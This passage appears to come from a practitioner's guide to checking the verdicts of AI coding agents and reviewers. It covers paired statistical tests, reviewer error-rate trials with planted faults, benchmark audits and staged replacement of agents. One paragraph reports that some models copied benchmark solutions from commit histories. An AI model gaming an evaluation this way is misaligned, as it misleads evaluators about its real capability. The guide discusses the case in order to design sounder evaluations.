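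A developer can compare an old agent with a new one by giving both the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. For example, the old agent might pass 28 of 40 tasks and the new one 31.

| | New agent passes | New agent fails | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Old agent passes | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Old agent fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

Both agents had the same result on 29 tasks, so those tasks aren't evidence that either is better. Of the remaining 11, the new agent passed seven and the old agent passed the other four.

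The exact McNemar test asks how surprising that split would be if neither agent were better. In that case, each of the 11 tasks would be equally likely to favour either agent, like the toss of a fair coin. The *p*-value is the probability that 11 tosses would split at least as unevenly as seven to four, in either direction:

*p* = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165 + 330) / 2¹¹ ≈ 0.55

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get zero, one, two, three or four heads in 11 tosses. A split at least this uneven would happen more than half the time between equally good agents, so the result doesn't support the claim that the new agent is better. The new agent would have needed to win at least ten of the 11 to get *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05.

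A high *p*-value does not show that the agents are equal. The new agent passed 7.5 percentage points more tasks, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 9 points worse to 24 points better. That range includes gains and losses large enough to matter to most developers. If the new agent really does win seven of every 11 tasks that only one agent passes, and such tasks are as common as they were here, a developer would need to run both agents on roughly 375 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

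Xiang and colleagues had a closer case when they compared the two ways of pairing Claude with GPT-5.5. The pair solved 13 problems only when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5, and five only when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude. This gives *p* = 0.096, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even before correction for multiple comparisons.

Comparing many candidates with the old agent requires a statistical correction because each extra comparison makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose a developer tests ten candidates that are no better or worse than the old agent, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The developer should test a winner chosen this way on a new set of tasks before trusting its score.

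The comparison should also include the old agent with better instructions or a repaired tool. Otherwise, a new agent that is given better instructions will get the credit for any improvement they cause.

### The gain exceeds the cost of changing

A replacement pays for itself if

*n* × (*q*₂ − *q*₁) × *s* > *c*

where *n* is the number of future tasks, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the success rates of the old and new agents, *s* is what each extra success saves and *c* is the cost of changing. For simplicity, this leaves out any difference in running costs. If the 7.5-point difference were real, each extra success saved 20 minutes of repairs and the change took four hours, the team would break even after 160 tasks. If the true difference were 2 points, it would take 600.

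Replacing an agent also requires testing the rest of the team. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a new model version can fundamentally change how a whole system behaves, and calls for re-testing any agent that has received a software update. For example, a new worker may pass more tasks alone than the old one but write reports that the orchestrator misreads.

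Wrongly replacing a running instance does far less harm than wrongly replacing a model, so the decision requires less evidence. Osmani's rule of stopping a worker after three stuck attempts is reasonable for an instance because, if the worker was about to succeed, the team loses one conversation and some of the worker's progress. The same three failures would be a poor reason to stop using the worker's model on every future project.

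## How developers can check a verdict before acting on it

A developer who receives the verdict "reject, search breaks on apostrophes" can often check it in a minute by typing an apostrophe into the search box. "Approved, no problems found" takes longer to check, and "replace this worker" takes longer still. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because a verdict that fails one needs no further checking. Experiments support some of the checks, while others rest on practitioners' judgement.

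### Ask for something to run

A reviewer should attach to every claim something that a developer can open or run.

| Verdict | What the reviewer attaches |
| :- | :- |
| "Search breaks on apostrophes" | The query, the error message and the part of the request that the result violates |
| "All tests pass" | The command, its full output and the identifier of the commit it ran on |
| "No problems found" | The files it read, the commands it ran and the inputs it tried |
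| "This worker keeps failing" | The log of each attempt and the brief that the worker received |

In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) requires evidence for every finding. This is one practitioner's rule, but an experiment on hardware code shows why it matters. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review short modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. When the models correctly called a module buggy, they identified the real defect 94% of the time. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. A developer who followed one of its false explanations could change working code and leave the bug in place.

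The reviewer should also write its reasons before its verdict. When the answer form put the verdict first, models in 15 cases gave one verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Asking for step-by-step reasons first raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. The change made little difference for models that already reasoned at length, but it is easy to try.

### Run it again in a clean environment

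Tests can pass on the author's machine because of a file that is missing from the commit. A developer can check for this by running the reviewer's command on a fresh copy of the exact commit, with pinned versions of its libraries installed. In Bronsdon's process, a lead agent reruns every check on the final commit, because a late fix can break something that an earlier run had covered.

Cuadron and Gupta took similar precautions when they built BOBA. They ran each test three times before and three times after the developers' change, so that a flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code, could not determine a result.

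An environment for testing an agent must also leave out the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped one coding benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Reading old commits is sensible in ordinary work, but an agent that finds the answer there during a test will look more capable than it is.

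### Use tests from outside the team

A test is most useful when someone other than the code's author or reviewer wrote it. Experimental evidence supports this, as passing the author's own tests barely lowered the risk of failure in BOBA. Before any agent starts work on Link Shelf, the developer could write down five searches and their expected results, including one search with an apostrophe and one that matches a private bookmark.

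An agent can draft such tests, but a person should read them. Danjou considers a generated test that nobody understands worse than no test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes model-written tests that failed on a project's real code and passed on a deliberately altered version. If the alteration introduced a bug, a team that keeps such a test will reject the correct code and accept the bug.

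Agents do better work when they can see some of the tests. When Cuadron and Gupta let GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 see the developers' tests for earlier requests, the models' success rate on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. But a test that an agent has seen is weaker evidence that its code works, because the agent can fit the code to the test. A reasonable compromise is to show agents the tests of existing behaviour and hold back those for the new feature.

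### Compare with a version that works

When a change should leave a program's results as they were, such as a rewrite for speed, a developer can use the old version's results as the expected answers. For Link Shelf, a developer can run a thousand stored searches through both versions and examine every difference. A similar comparison revealed the bad layout change in TheBotCompany's LaTeX compiler after Apollo had passed it.

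A new feature has no earlier version to match, but developers can still check its tests by running them on a known-good version. Cuadron and Gupta kept a request only if its new tests failed before the human developers' change and passed after it. If a test also fails on code the team knows is correct, the test or its environment is at fault.

### Check the test as well

Even well-known benchmarks contain many bad tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark five months earlier, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

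An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

OpenAI describes four kinds of fault in requests and tests. Overly strict tests require details that are not in the request, and underspecified requests leave out behaviour that the tests require. Both cause false rejections. Low-coverage tests cause false acceptances because incomplete work can pass them. Misleading requests point the agent towards behaviour that fails the tests.

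Models can pass broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if they pass every sound task. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete work, or the models may have guessed or remembered what a strict test required.

A few bad tests can also distort a trial of reviewers. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of correct and buggy modules and found that in six of them the "bug" was only a quirk of the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 times that reviewers had seemed to miss a bug.

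When code fails a test, the developer should compare both with the written request. If a competent programmer could not have known from the request what the test requires, the developer should fix the request or the test before blaming the agent that wrote the code.

### Measure the reviewer

Developers can judge how far to trust a reviewer's approvals by testing the reviewer on work whose quality they already know.

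1. Choose 50 merged changes that have worked without known trouble for several months.
2. Make a faulty twin of each, either by restoring a real past bug or by planting a new one. Confirm that at least one sound test passes on the good version and fails on its twin.
3. Remove clues such as comments, file names and commit messages that reveal which is which. Keep the answers where the reviewer cannot read them.
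4. Shuffle all 100 versions and give each to a fresh session of the reviewer, with the same tools and time that it has in normal use.
5. Count the faulty versions it accepts and the good versions it rejects. Count a fault as caught only if the reviewer names the right one.

Both BOBA and RTLReviewBench use matched pairs like these. Their results differ widely, and a team's own changes may not resemble the code in either, so neither is a safe substitute for a local trial. BOBA's Claude reviewers erred mostly by accepting wrong code, whereas 11 of the 12 models in RTLReviewBench missed at most 3.5% of the bugs but wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. RTLReviewBench's modules were no longer than 134 lines, each came with a specification, and older models had written most of the bugs. BOBA's faults came from agents that had usually tested their work before submitting it.

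### How much 50 faults can show

Suppose the reviewer catches 40 of the 50 faults. Its catch rate in the trial is 80%, but another 50 faults might have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of faults and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The reviewer may miss as few as one fault in nine or as many as one in three. With 160 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%.

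Suppose the reviewer also rejects 5 of the 50 good changes, a false rejection rate of 10% with an interval from about 4% to 21%. If 8.6% of incoming work is wrong, as in BOBA's main runs, and the reviewer catches 80% of it, about 2% of the changes it accepts will be wrong and about 57% of its rejections will be mistaken. With the same catch rate, the share of mistaken rejections ranges from 37% to 74% across the interval for false rejections. The trial would therefore give the developer some reason to rely on the reviewer's approvals, but not to let its rejections discard work automatically.

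The formula assumes that the faults are independent examples of the faults the team cares about. Fifty versions of the same missing check for an apostrophe would show only how well the reviewer spots that one mistake.

### Why planted faults may be too easy

The quickest way to plant faults is mutation, in which a program makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Some of the altered copies, called mutants, contain no fault. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) lists four kinds: cosmetic edits, rewrites that give the same results, changes that matter only for inputs the specification excludes, and changes to code that never runs. If a reviewer approves one of these, a careless trial would count the approval as a missed fault.

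Even when planted faults are genuine, they may be easier to find than the bugs models introduce themselves. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 designs. Across all 12 models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so a trial with planted bugs alone would have made missed bugs look about a third as common. A planted bug such as a swapped operator changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code it generated to look right.

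*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap. The F1 score, which combines the share of findings that are right with the share of bugs found, fell from 0.847 to 0.066 on samples with only real bugs. Such a steep fall probably depends on the particular samples and scoring, since Mahmud's reviewers still caught 94% of the real bugs. Still, the paper plausibly attributes the gap to the nature of the planted bugs, which were usually confined to about five lines, followed familiar patterns and came one at a time.

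The best evidence that mutants resemble real faults comes from Google. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed. For 1,043 of them (about 70%), the old tests missed at least one mutant in the affected lines that the tests added with the fix caught, so a test written earlier to catch that mutant might have prevented the bug.

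Petrović and colleagues inspected a sample of 50 of the remaining bugs and found 23 that no obvious kind of mutation could have represented, such as subtle configuration errors. If the sample is typical, this applies to about 14% of all the bugs. Mutation can show whether a team has built its chosen algorithm correctly, but not whether the choice was right. Because the study measured tests rather than reviewers, it supports using mutants as a partial stand-in for real faults but doesn't show that reviewers would find them as hard to spot.

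A project's own history is a better source of bugs for a trial. Facebook's tool in *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) learned its mutations from past bugs instead of only general rules. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used real bugs directly. Its best review agent found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught before a merge, but only 64.2% of those people found afterwards. A trial should include both kinds, because a team most needs a new reviewer to catch the bugs that earlier reviewers missed.

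### What a verdict may trigger

The more harm a wrong decision would do, and the harder it is to undo, the more evidence should come first.

| Action | Evidence needed first | Who decides |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The same worker tries again | A specific finding | An agent, for about four rounds at most |
| Another agent rewrites the code | A failure that the developer or a program has reproduced | An agent, if outside tests then pass and the old version remains available |
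| A low-risk change merges | Passing outside tests and a reviewer with a measured error rate | An agent or program, with a person checking a sample |
| A sensitive change merges | The same evidence, plus a list of what the reviewer checked | A person |
| A fresh instance takes over a task | The same failure several times | The orchestrator |
| A role or model changes | A trial on shared tasks | A person |

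This division is a judgement, partly supported by experiments. A retry is fairly safe even when the verdict is wrong. In BOBA, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points, but wrongly rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of checking. Repeated bare rejections also brought diminishing returns, and no round after the fourth raised the share of mistakes repaired by more than 3 percentage points.

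A rewrite is riskier. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's correct programs by rewriting them, so the developer should run the same tests on the old and new versions and keep the old one unless the new one does better.

Cloudflare's rules for its reviewing agents favour approval. A single warning does not prevent approval, but the system revokes it if several warnings suggest a risky pattern. An engineer can override the system by commenting "break glass". In the first month, engineers did this on 288 of 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6%. This low rate suggests that wrong blocks rarely held up urgent work. It is weak evidence about wrong approvals, because engineers have nothing to override when the system approves a faulty change.

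### Try out a replacement before switching

A new role or model needs its own trial. The procedure here follows ordinary practice for releasing software, and its use for replacing coding agents is based on judgement.

1. Save the old configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and notes.
2. Give both agents the same tasks from the same starting state and compare them with the paired test. Include tasks that the old agent usually passes, so that the trial can reveal new weaknesses. Also test the old agent with better instructions.
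3. Let the new agent work on current tasks without merging its changes.
4. Assign it a small random share of real tasks and compare failed tests, reverted changes and cost with the old agent's.
5. Raise the share in steps. Decide beforehand which results will send all the work back to the old agent.

Switching gradually limits the damage from a worse agent but also makes the problem slower to detect. If a team makes 200 changes a week and the new agent breaks an extra 5% of its changes, switching completely would add about ten broken changes a week, while giving the new agent 10% of the work would add about one. But the new agent would then make only 20 changes a week, so there is a 36% chance that a given week shows none of the extra failures (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The team should therefore end each stage after a set number of completed tasks rather than a set number of weeks.

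The old configuration may stop working if a provider withdraws a hosted model, so the team should rehearse the switch back. Cloudflare's system can redirect reviews to other models within five seconds. When a model fails, the system waits two minutes and then sends a single request to check whether the service has recovered. These controls respond to outages, not poor judgement, but a team could use similar ones to undo a bad replacement.

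### When checking costs more than the error

People cannot read code as fast as agents write it. Bronsdon tells developers to stop reading code unless a failure would be truly serious, because reading it slows their agents down. Reading more code may also not make a review more thorough. Salesforce engineers describe reviewers who respond to large changes by checking only the surface or approving code they don't understand.

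The argument has arithmetic on its side. A person's review pays for itself only if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the share of changes that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that the person catches, *L* is the loss from a wrong change and *c* is the cost of one review. If 2% of changes are wrong, a person catches half of them and a review costs $25 of the person's time, then review pays only where a mistake would cost more than $2,500. A misplaced button costs less than that. Publishing users' private bookmarks could cost far more.

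This is a good argument against reading every line of every change, but developers can still check riskier changes more thoroughly. Cloudflare already does this with its automatic reviews. The smallest changes get two agents at an average cost of $0.20, mid-sized ones get four at $0.67, and the rest get at least seven at $1.68. Any change to security-sensitive files gets the full review, whereas a rule based only on size would give a one-line change to the login code the cheapest one.

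People can also divide their own time by risk. They can rerun the evidence for most changes, read the code only for the riskiest, and examine a random sample of the changes that merged without human involvement. The sample matters because the classifier that sorts changes by risk can also be wrong. Even if 50 sampled changes contain no faults, the 95% interval for the fault rate runs from zero to about 7%, so the team should keep sampling.

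Besides risky changes, people need to check for problems that agents judge poorly or lack the information to catch. Cloudflare says its agents struggle to judge a design's direction, effects on other systems and faults that depend on exact timing, so its system does not replace human review. Danjou no longer reads changes line by line, but he does a final check against what his company knows but never wrote down, such as a promise to a customer. He and Bronsdon describe what works for them, but neither offers a controlled comparison with reading the code in full.

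### Checklist

| Before acting on a verdict | Main support |
| :- | :- |
| Get the reasons first, then the verdict | Experiment on hardware code |
| Get a failing input, log, commit or command for each claim | Practitioners' judgement, plus evidence of false explanations |
| Rerun it on the exact commit in a clean environment | Practitioners' judgement and standard experimental practice |
| Run tests that neither author nor reviewer wrote | Experiments |
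| Check the tests against the request and a known-good version | Audits of benchmarks |
| Measure both of the reviewer's error rates, using real past faults where possible | Experiments |
| Match the action to the evidence and to the harm a mistake would do | Mostly judgement |
| Try a replacement on shared tasks, switch gradually and keep the old configuration | Statistical reasoning and judgement |
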